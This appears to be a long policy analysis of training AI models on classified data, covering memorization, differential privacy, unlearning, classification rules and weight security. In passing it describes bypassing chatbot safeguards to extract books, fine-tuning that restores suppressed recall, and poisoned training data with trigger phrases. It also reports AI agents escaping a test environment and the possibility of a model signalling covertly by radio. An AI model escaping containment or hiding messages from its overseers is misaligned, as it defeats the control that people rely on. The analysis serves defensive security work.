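Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In their best runs on the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok, and GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter.

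These figures are not a ranking of the companies, because the settings differed from model to model. Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorized, yet most of their runs recovered 10% or less of a book. Companies have since replaced all four models, but the results show that a commercial model can hold an entire book while its maker's safeguards prevent users from extracting most of it.

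Famous books are an extreme case, because copies and quotations of them appear all over the internet. A classified report might appear in a training set only once. But intelligence analysts quote earlier reports in summaries, briefings and assessments, so an important secret is likely to appear more often than a trivial one.

### What makes a model retain a secret

Repetition matters most, and its effect depends on the size of the whole training set. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions, each up to 256 times, into some of the training sets. A password that appeared once left a stronger trace in models trained on the smaller set than in those trained on the larger one. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training.

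*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) showed that larger models generally memorize more. But Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found only marginal differences between models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, although a 1-billion-weight model memorized less.

Fine-tuning on a small set of documents is riskier than including the same documents in a huge training set. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) studied a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They hid random eight-digit numbers among 2,000 ordinary training examples and made three training passes over the set. The table converts the average amount stored into a rough chance that the model gives the right number when asked once.

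| Appearances in the training set | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Rough chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

A number that appeared once in the training data was still practically safe, but a user who asked a few hundred times for one that appeared four times would probably see it among the answers, without knowing which answer was right. Someone might notice the repeated questions on a monitored network, but a thief who had copied the weights could ask as often as they liked.

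The type of training also mattered. The figures in the table come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers it is shown. When Tan and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, the model stored none of the planted secrets. It almost never guessed them, so it never got a reward for them. The model had only half a billion weights, and a model trained with other reward designs might store more.

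Adapters are small but can still hold many documents. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-weight model could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data, which would be enough for at least a thousand of the intelligence reports in the earlier example.

Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger training set and placing it early in training. Building a military model by fine-tuning a commercial one on classified reports would do the reverse, since the secrets would come last and in a comparatively small set.

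### Cleaning the data

Removing duplicates works well against word-for-word recall. Morris and colleagues carefully removed repeated passages from ordinary web text before training models on it. Once the training set was large enough, the models reproduced passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. But software that looks for repeated wording will not detect that 30 reports state the same fact in different words.

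Filtering sensitive documents out before training is the most reliable remedy. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and when Cooper and colleagues tested it on one, they recovered only famous quotations that also appear elsewhere, such as verses from the King James Bible. An agency training a model on classified reports could remove the names of its informants and still have useful material, but if it removed everything sensitive, it would have little reason to train on the reports.

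### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. During training, the software caps the influence of each example and adds random noise to every update. The guarantee compares two training runs that differ in a single example. For any set of outcomes S,

Pr[outcome in S, with the example] ≤ e^ε × Pr[outcome in S, without it] + δ

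A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Google trained its *VaultGemma* (2025) model with differential privacy from the start, using an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. If someone had a one-in-a-million chance of getting a code from a model that never saw it, an ε of 2 would limit their chance with a model trained on it to about e² times that, or 7.4 in a million.

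The guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens, and it weakens quickly when a secret appears in several. If a secret appears in five sequences, the multiplier rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the one-in-a-million chance could grow to about 2%. If it appears in ten, the formula sets no limit. These are worst cases, and actual leakage may be much lower. When Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples, it detected no memorization.

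The protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size answered 40%. Google compares VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. An early experiment in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) had suggested that the loss of capability would be smaller. The approach eliminated memorization of a planted secret and raised the model's error measure by only 10%, though training took 10 to 100 times as long.

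Differential privacy makes a model much worse at learning facts, which are what an intelligence agency would want it to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-weight model on Wikipedia articles that were new to it, then asked it to write about AI topics from those articles. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its factual claims were correct. With differential privacy at ε = 8, 31.6% were correct, no better than the 32.9% the model scored before fine-tuning. It often produced false statements instead of leaving out what it had failed to learn.

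In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older and smaller model, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional countries. With ordinary training, the model learned facts that appeared only once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times in every pass.

Differential privacy therefore suits an agency that wants a model to learn the vocabulary and format of its reports, but it largely prevents the model from learning what the reports say.

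### Refusals, filters and unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but text the model has memorized can stay in its weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compared two public versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The raw version readily reproduced parts of books, while the chatbot version hardly did. After they fine-tuned the chatbot on Haruki Murakami's novels, it regained most of its recall of other authors' books.

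Liu and colleagues' headline claim, that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much less well supported. Cooper, who worked on both of the book studies described earlier, objects that their measure counts matches as short as five words, pools 100 attempts at each passage and uses prompts that may supply some of the wording. By Liu and colleagues' own breakdown, for books by authors outside the fine-tuning data, only 5.6% of the matched text was in runs of 50 words or more. Still, their longest unbroken matches exceed 460 words, too long to be coincidence, and Cooper agrees that fine-tuning can bring back memorized text.

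Filters that check a model's output have a similar weakness. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) tested a filter that blocked exact copies of training text. The filter cut the number of documents a model reproduced from more than 12,000 to 4, but near-copies can still get through. In Google's tests of its Gemma 3 models, near-copies were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones. Someone who steals the weights can also run the model without the filter or train it to stop refusing requests.

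Unlearning tries to remove selected knowledge from a trained model, usually by training it further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers, but the knowledge often comes back. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained "unlearned" models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, which showed that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights and unlearning had only made it harder to reach.

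Further training can restore removed knowledge even when the training data is unrelated to it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which examines why harmless training can undo unlearning, calls current methods fragile. Researchers are still proposing more robust ones, including those in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) and *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026). A method that withstands every known way of recovering the knowledge may still fail against a new one, so an agency could not safely treat an unlearned model as if it had never been trained on the secrets.

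An agency can remove what a model learned from classified reports more simply if it trains only an adapter on them and never merges the adapter into the main model. Deleting the adapter file then leaves only the original model. The adapter would need the same protection as the reports.

### Inference from several facts

A model can also reveal a secret that isn't written in any document. Suppose one report mentions extra fuel deliveries to an airfield, another a longer runway and a third the transfer of a bomber crew. A model trained on all three might reveal where bombers will be based, although none of the reports includes that information.

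Wei and colleagues found that even small models trained on chat conversations could reveal personal traits of the participants that the conversations did not state. They trained their test models on such conversations so that others could study the effect. Researchers have measured it far less than word-for-word recall.

Most of the remedies work poorly against inference. An output filter has no original sentence to compare with the answer. Removing duplicates does not help, because the three reports are different documents. Differential privacy limits what the model learns from each report but still lets it learn patterns that appear across many of them. Retrieval with permission checks works better, because the model can combine only documents that the user is already allowed to read.

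Testers can find out whether a model's answer came from training on classified reports by asking the same question of a copy that was never trained on them. If the copy answers just as well, the model probably worked the answer out from public information, and removing the reports would not stop it from answering.

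## How classification rules treat a trained model

If an agency fine-tuned a model on Secret reports, the tuned weights would probably be Secret too. No public guidance settles this, so the conclusion rests on rules written for documents and databases. Under those rules, the tuned copy would have to stay inside a classified enclave, possibly for decades, and only people cleared for everything in its training data could use it.

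### What the official guidance covers

ISOO, which sets the government's marking standards, issued its guidance on AI on March 30, 2026. ISOO (2026) forbids agency staff from putting classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for classified data. It also advises agencies to consult their technical and classification staff before allowing such data on any AI system.

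The notice distinguishes between systems that keep learning from their users and systems that stay fixed until a developer changes them. It has no rule on how to mark a model after training or on whether weights can be classified. No other notice on ISOO's list, which runs to early November 2026, has AI in its title. Agencies may have unpublished internal rules.

*Securing Sensitive AI*, a blog post from the technology vendor Everforth ECS, states that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". The text of the rules mostly supports the company's opinion.

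### Weights as a derivative of secret documents

Derivative classification covers more than copying. The National Archives definition, which ClearanceJobs quotes, includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. Training on Secret reports fits this wording if the weights retain any of the reports' content. People cannot read the weights directly, but they cannot read a compressed file either, and a Secret report stays classified when it is compressed.

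The counterargument is that the rules classify information, not everything exposed to it. An analyst who has read Secret cables can write an unclassified memo that reveals nothing from them. By the same reasoning, a model that had retained nothing secret would be unclassified. But a model can memorize text that nobody has managed to extract, and no test can yet confirm that it has retained nothing secret, so most officials would probably refuse to declare the weights unclassified.

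Under *Classified National Security Information* (2010), ISOO's binding directive to agencies in the Code of Federal Regulations, a document takes the level of its most sensitive portion. One Top Secret report among 100,000 Secret ones in the training data would therefore make the whole model Top Secret. Each paragraph of an ordinary document has its own mark, so a reader can reuse the unclassified paragraphs. Nobody can mark off an unclassified part of a model, because training spreads the influence of each report across a very large number of weights. When the material itself can't be marked, the directive requires the originator to give holders written instructions for protecting it.

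Derived material also stays classified until the last of its sources is due to be declassified. Most classification decisions last up to 25 years, but information that would reveal a human intelligence source can stay classified for up to 75. One such report in the training data could keep a model classified until about 2100.

The directive's rule for databases comes closest to describing a chatbot. When a database holds material at several levels and the system can't determine the right mark for a query result, the result takes the highest level in the database and must carry a warning not to use it as a source for derivative classification. Under this rule, an analyst who wanted to put a model's answer in a report would have to find the original document or consult the agency's classification guide, which lists what is secret and at what level. A fine-tuned model can't reliably identify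 which of 100,000 reports an answer came from, so the analyst might have to do the search that the model was supposed to replace.

### Unclassified data that becomes secret together

The government can classify a compilation of facts even if no single item in it is classified. Under the directive, an employee may mark a compilation derivatively if existing guidance already covers it. If the compilation reveals something new, an official with original classification authority has to decide whether to classify it.

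This rule could apply to a model that had never seen a classified document, such as one the Pentagon might train on unclassified fuel orders, duty rosters and maintenance logs. An official can read a folder of such papers and judge what they reveal together, but what a model reveals depends on what users ask, and nobody can list every revealing question in advance. The government-tuned models on GenAI.mil may already raise this problem, depending on what the Pentagon trained them on.

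An agency could decide whether to classify a trained model by having specialists question it before release, as the National Nuclear Security Administration's experts question Claude, and classifying it if they could extract a secret. The result would be provisional, because a more skilled questioner might succeed later, after thousands of people had used the model.

### A copy that cannot come back

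Data moves easily from an unclassified network to a classified one, but moving it the other way requires a review to confirm that nothing secret goes with it. Reviewers can check a ten-page report for secrets but not a model with 70 billion weights, so a copy tuned on the classified network has to stay there.

A lab that tunes a copy of its model on classified data cannot merge the tuned weights into its commercial model, train the commercial model on the copy's answers, or bring back logs of the questions the copy got wrong. Cleared engineers could bring back general lessons, such as a training setting that worked well, if those revealed nothing classified. A lab therefore has less reason to assign its best people to classified tuning than to work that improves every product it sells.

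Tuning also has to be repeated inside the enclave for every new base model. Suppose a lab releases a model every four months, and moving it into the enclave, tuning it and testing it takes six weeks. Analysts would get each model six weeks after the public and use it until it was five and a half months old. Training only an adapter would not avoid this, because an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. Each round would mostly take computing time and testing, because the agency could reuse the data and methods it keeps in the enclave.

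Press accounts of the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data do not establish who would own the tuned weights, though The Decoder reports that the department would own the data. A lab might legally own weights that most of its employees could not access.

### Users cleared for only part of the data

Aalok Mehta's warning about a single military model, reported by Engadget, applies to compartments as well as to clearance levels.

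Suppose an agency trains a model on compartments A and B. It has approved 300 analysts for A and 200 for B, including 40 approved for both. An analyst with access only to A asks the model about a foreign shipyard, and the model combines an A report with a B report in its answer. The analyst has now received B material without approval and cannot tell. If the agency applied the rules strictly, only the 40 analysts approved for both compartments could use the model, out of 460 approved for at least one. Each additional compartment would shrink the group further.

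The agency could train a separate model for each compartment. This would keep the secrets apart but leave each model with little training data. *DOMBA* (2024) found in experiments that training one model per access level can make the models substantially less useful for this reason. The 40 analysts would also have two models, neither of which could connect information from A with information from B. Training a model for every combination of compartments would solve that, but ten compartments have 1,023 combinations.

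DOMBA trains two submodels on different sets of compartments and combines the probabilities they give each word, keeping the result close to the lower one. If one submodel has learned a code name and gives it a 60% chance of coming next, while the other gives it almost no chance, the combined model will almost never produce it. For users approved for a compartment, engineers train the other submodel on that compartment too, so that the combined model can produce its secrets. The method works only if compartments that share secrets are in the same set, but intelligence reports often quote reports from other compartments.

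Cryptographic keys could also divide a model's abilities among users. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a model that behaves one way by default and another way for users with a secret key, which specifies how to rearrange the same weights. The design is meant for labs that publish their weights but want to restrict some abilities. An agency could use it to give groups of analysts different access, but the weight file would still contain the secrets, so it would stay classified.

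Retrieval with permission checks keeps secrets out of the weights. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes tying such a system to clearance levels. Retrieval also fits the marking rules, because an answer can cite its sources and take its classification level from them. But it depends on correct labels and does not teach the model the vocabulary or habits of a specialized field. An agency could teach the model some of these by tuning it on less sensitive material.

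Output filters leave the mixed model as it is and check each answer before the user sees it. The filter has to recognize B's secrets in any wording, so it needs the same protection as B. The user can also learn from a refusal that the subject is sensitive.

Even a good filter would fail regularly. If the 420 analysts who lack one of the two compartments each asked 20 questions, they would get 8,400 answers a day. If one answer in a thousand contained material from the wrong compartment and the filter caught 99% of those, about 21 would get through in a working year. Each would be an unauthorized disclosure, which the agency would have to investigate if anyone noticed it. These rates are invented, but with any imperfect filter the number of failures grows with the number of users.

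| Approach | Who can use it in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One model for both compartments | 40 analysts | Excludes most of the people who need it |
| One model per compartment | All 460, each within their own compartments | Less training data; cannot connect A with B |
| Retrieval with permission checks | All 460 | Depends on correct labels; the model does not learn the subject |
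| Mixed model with an output filter | All 460 | Some secrets get through |

Retrieval is the best of these for most purposes. A mixed model makes sense mainly for a small group that already has access to everything, such as the senior analysts who combine intelligence from many sources.

Retrieval and filters would work better if computers could look up what is secret and at what level. A pilot that the Pentagon began in October 2026 may help. It will test an Air Force system that uses AI tools to manage classification (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the single reference for all of the department's original classification decisions. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that faster declassification could help an adversary piece together secrets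 from items that look harmless individually. Automated marking could also repeat one mistake across thousands of documents.

### Questions, scores and refusal rules

Testing also produces secret material. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the government to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab might learn that its model is covered without seeing the test.

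Test questions can be secret even without their answers, because a well-chosen question about a weapon shows which step is hard. A list of such questions is close to an outline of the problem.

More detailed scores reveal more. Suppose testers ask a model 100 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and the lab knows how the model replied. If the testers return a mark for each question, the lab can work out all 100 answers, which is up to 100 bits of secret information. A single total has only 101 possible values, so it conveys less than 7 bits. A total is much easier to release, but it gives the lab little help in finding what to fix.

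Refusal rules create a similar conflict. A filter that blocks dangerous questions has to run on the lab's ordinary servers, which serve most of its customers. If engineers built the filter from a Secret list of warning signs, the filter might itself be Secret and could not run there, so the National Nuclear Security Administration wrote its list for Anthropic's classifier at a level it could share. A public filter also reveals some information about its rules, because anyone can send it many slightly different questions and see which ones it refuses.

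The same limit applies to training. A lab could not train its commercial model on transcripts of classified tests to fix the faults those tests exposed. It would have to write unclassified examples of the same kind of fault, train on those, and then ask the testers to check the result.

### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

Ordinary classification decisions fall under Executive Order 13526, which covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. A discovery that a lab makes with its own money and model normally falls outside the order, however dangerous it is.

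Nuclear secrets are the exception because the Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of who produced it. A weapon design is therefore secret from the moment someone works it out, and lawyers call such information "born secret". The Department of Energy (2018) lists the act and its own regulation, 10 CFR Part 1045, separately from the executive order among the sources of its marking rules. People who mark Restricted Data need special training every two years, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal rules. The training covers the limits on their authority to remove nuclear portions from a document, so they can't simply cut those portions out and release the rest.

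The government's best-known attempt to enforce this idea against private citizens came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, factory tours and interviews. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish his article. The Energy Department said it contained Restricted Data, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication. Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

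The case ended without a ruling on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional. In September a Madison newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

The rule still has force. In 2001 the Energy Department used it to classify parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed privately. In principle, the rule would also cover a weapon design that a chatbot put together from public sources, as Morland did. It is much less clear whether the chatbot's weights would then be Restricted Data. They contain only public facts and the general ability to combine them. Treating that ability as secret would mean classifying any sufficiently capable model, including ones that millions of people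 already use.

### The dispute over cryptography

Cryptography has no born-secret rule, which became a practical problem in December 2026. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks developed with its Claude Mythos Preview model, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and one on a shortened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither affected any system in use.

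In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, but VandeHei could not tell whether all of them did.

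The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) had said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had previously planned.

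The statement did not announce a pause, and it defended testing models for such abilities before release. Accounts since then conflict. Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work, and that new rules could require researchers to hold clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Part of the conflict may be over what counts as a pause, since a lab could stop looking for new attacks and still test each new model's abilities.

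The main public case against a slowdown is *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. She supports holding back details while defenders prepare, and welcomes closer coordination between labs and security agencies. But she argues that people trust encryption because experts have tried for decades to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few labs. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

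*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for a technology policy think tank, also argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed to attack. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts told the government that controls would harm national security.

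These arguments are strong against the idea that a pause would stop other countries from making the same discoveries. They are weaker against the fear, which VandeHei attributes to some intelligence officials, that China could steal the labs' work. Theft doesn't require mathematical skill, so if American labs are well ahead and poorly secured, each new result could reach China sooner than China would have found it. The labs' main reason for continuing, to give defenders early warning, is also somewhat weaker now that the NSA has told everyone to switch, though further research would still show which systems are most urgent to replace and whether the new standards are sound.

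The government has no obvious legal power to impose a pause. Compliance with the June order on AI testing is voluntary, and the order's text rules out using it to require licenses for new models. But VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which suggests that labs find informal requests hard to refuse. Patent law lets the government keep a private invention secret, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. There is a precedent for a voluntary arrangement. In 1981, after a clash with the NSA, a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers submit papers to the agency before publishing them.

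Clearances would give the government more control over a lab's research, even if the lab agreed to them in order to keep doing that research. If the lab's cryptographers worked under a classified contract, the government could classify their results because they were produced for it. The lab would then need the NSA's permission to publish, and most of its foreign researchers could not take part.

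Classifying a model's results would leave the model itself unclassified. A model that found a weakness once could probably find it again for anyone who had the weights and enough computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used encryption, but someone who stole the weights could try to remove those safeguards.

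## What contractor rules leave unprotected at an AI lab

The rules that come with a facility clearance protect the government's classified information. They don't cover a lab's commercial model weights, so a lab could follow every rule and still have its best model stolen.

A lab could have a cleared subsidiary, an accredited SCIF and a clean record with DCSA, and keep the Pentagon's sensitive unclassified files on a network that meets all 110 CMMC requirements, while its newest model sits on a commercial training cluster and copies of it run on the servers that answer customers. Thiergart (2025) says in *Security* that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops. None of these machines holds government information, so neither the NISPOM rule nor CMMC applies to them.

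The contractor rules would be awkward to extend to the weights. A classified report can stay in a safe until someone needs it, but a lab earns money from a commercial model by letting strangers use it over the internet all day, and the chips running the model have to hold its weights in readable form.

The table compares the contractor rules with RAND's SL3, which most leading labs have been working toward, and with the Task Force's draft for SL5.

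| Protection | NISPOM rule | CMMC Level 2 | SL3 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Classified information | Sensitive unclassified government data | Model weights | Weights, research secrets, training data and outputs |
| Vetting | Government clearance | Basic screening by the employer | The lab's own checks and an insider-threat program | The lab's own checks, modeled on the government's |
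| Two-person approval | Only for some material | No | Some labs require it for access to weights | Required for operations on weights |
| Isolation from the internet | Yes, for classified systems | No, but the company must control connections | No, because the model serves customers online | Complete |
| Shielding against emissions | When the customer agency requires it | No | No | Shielded rooms and racks |
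| Limits on outbound data | Review before data leaves a classified system; no cap | Monitoring; no cap | Interfaces that make the full weights hard to copy | A cap that hardware enforces |
| Chip security | Nothing specific to AI chips | Nothing specific to AI chips | Ordinary commercial chips | Chips that keep weights encrypted outside their own circuits |
| Outside inspection | DCSA | Mostly self-assessment | None by law | None yet; the company approves its own sites |

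The government's rule has the best vetting and the only regular inspectors, but it does not address the theft of a very large file from a system that must stay in constant use. CMMC is weaker in almost every row. Under the current pause, companies assess themselves every three years, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. They may also receive a contract before meeting every requirement, if they meet the rest within 180 days.

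### Where the security levels come from

RAND (2024) based its scale on interviews with 32 people, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so earlier. The others were government security specialists, industry security executives and insider-threat experts. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribed employees and tampered hardware. It includes a method if there was evidence that attackers had used it against real systems, if most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

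The experts then estimated how feasible each route would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top operations of leading states. RAND averaged their answers, and each security level describes what should stop the matching class. The levels are therefore informed judgments. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. No official body certifies the levels, so calling a lab "SL3" is an opinion.

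RAND focused on weights because a thief who has them needs little else to run the model, only its basic design, which is easier to steal, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to defend than research ideas, because frontier models take up terabytes, and staff and customers can use a model through an interface that returns its answers without exposing its weights.

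### How the SL5 draft would guard the weights

Thiergart and colleagues propose placing small networks, called "weight enclaves", inside a larger one to defend against an attacker with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The larger network can link several sites but has no connection to the internet. Researchers work on it, and AI models can run experiments there in confined environments. The enclaves contain the weights and the only machines that can read them. Each enclave stays within one facility and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed.

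Hardware at the enclave's edge caps how much data can leave each second. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure, because the right cap depends on the size of the model. For example, a 2-terabyte model would leave over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour. With a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, the theft would take about 231 days, even if the thief used all of the permitted bandwidth. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need 58 days. The lab still has to notice the theft in that time, so the draft also calls for monitoring the traffic.

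A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would let out about 25,000 tokens of text a second, enough for several thousand researchers. A public chatbot needs far more. If 100 million users each received 1,000 tokens a day, the lab would send out about 400 gigabytes daily, and a connection that size could carry out the whole model in five days. The cap therefore suits a model that a lab uses internally, the only kind of deployment the draft's network supports. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a lab at SL5 could keep serving customers. It could probably sell an older model from ordinary servers and keep its strongest one inside, but it would lose a lot of revenue.

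The draft's building requirements follow SCIF standards and in places exceed them. To contain the radio signals that computers give off, the draft requires shielded rooms with their own filtered power. Machines that hold weights must also sit in shielded racks that cut the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion, partly because of a new concern that an advanced model might vary its own computations to send messages by radio. Cables carrying enclave traffic between buildings must run through hardened, alarmed conduit even when the traffic is encrypted, whereas SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

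Chips are the hardest part. In an ordinary server, the main processor can read the memory of the AI chips it controls, so a hacker who takes over the processor can copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that block this access, an approach called confidential computing. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them only inside itself and encrypt everything it sent to neighboring chips. It would run only signed code and could prove to a distant computer which software it was running.

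Commercial chips only partly protect model weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs do not try to resist physical attack. Even if the chips run only signed code, an attacker could leak the weights by chaining together approved operations that are each harmless alone.

A lab cannot add security features to a chip after buying it. The manufacturer has to design them in, which takes years, so a lab must persuade it long before the features are needed. There is commercial demand for confidential computing, though. Gekker and colleagues note that banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses want proof that an AI company cannot read their data, which the same hardware provides. Their experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, and Microsoft and Amazon are working with OpenAI and Anthropic to bring it to inference.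 Training has received less attention, although the unfinished model and the methods behind it are just as sensitive.

Thiergart and colleagues leave three large questions open, including how far to trust private vetting, which they doubt, and whether a lab can reliably detect malicious data. An air gap does not keep such data out, because a lab trains its models on text, code and images from elsewhere. An attacker could plant examples that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. Under their draft, all outside data goes to a separate staging area, where software screens it and people review what the software flags. No known detector holds up against a skilled attacker, and researchers may not find one that does.

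The draft also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between a lab's sites against a leading state. It puts two encryption devices from different suppliers on each connection, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It still allows weights to travel between sites only on encrypted drives, so two sites training one model might have to combine their results once a day by courier.

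### Where labs stand

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, that a few might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. This was one person's impression from working with the companies, and it is now 18 months old. Labs do not publish ratings to check it against.

Their published commitments are broadly consistent with the estimate. Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It included two-person approval for access to weights, a list of approved software for staff computers and a preliminary cap on outgoing data. The standard was not meant to stop state programs that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to RAND's levels and recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues recommend SL5 for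 the same kind of model.

Companies write these commitments themselves and can revise them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and found that most risk management was still voluntary. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to report on their safety practices. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, observe that such laws leave others to set the substantive thresholds, so a lab with weak security can comply by describing it accurately.

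RAND counts one publicly known leak of a leading model's weights, or perhaps two, and nobody can undo such a leak. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with outside researchers in early 2023, and someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came through outsiders who had received the weights legitimately, so each copy a lab delivers, including to a government, adds a place from which the model can leak.

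Hackers have also gained access to research ideas. The New York Times reported in 2024 that someone had broken into OpenAI's internal discussion forum the year before and read employees' conversations about the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Isolation must also keep AI agents from getting out, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when its agents escaped a test environment.

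### When SL5 could be ready

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 in 2028 or 2029, meaning that a lab could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Gekker and colleagues estimate at least five years, which runs to 2031 or later if counted from early 2026. Some of the gap arises because a lab has the option once it has suitable rooms, chips and staff, while Gekker and colleagues mean working protection against a state with a billion-dollar budget. They give no calculation for the five years.

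Which date is closer probably depends on chips. A lab can build secure rooms in a year or two, but if a manufacturer agreed in 2026 to redesign a chip, it would be unlikely to fill data centers before 2028 or 2029. The Task Force's date therefore leaves almost no room for delay, and it may already have moved. In 2025 Thiergart spoke of offering the option within three years, or by spring 2028, and judged that the field had started about three years late.

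Even the earlier date may be too late, because OpenAI's leaders have said they expect automated AI researchers by 2028. The best protection available by then may be SL4, which Gekker and colleagues think labs could reach in two to three years. SL4 should stop most state operations, but not the top-priority ones.

### What Congress has ordered

Congress has begun to write rules that cover model weights. Gekker and colleagues cite one proposal as Section 1627, its number in the draft that GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarizes. It became law in December 2025 as Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026.

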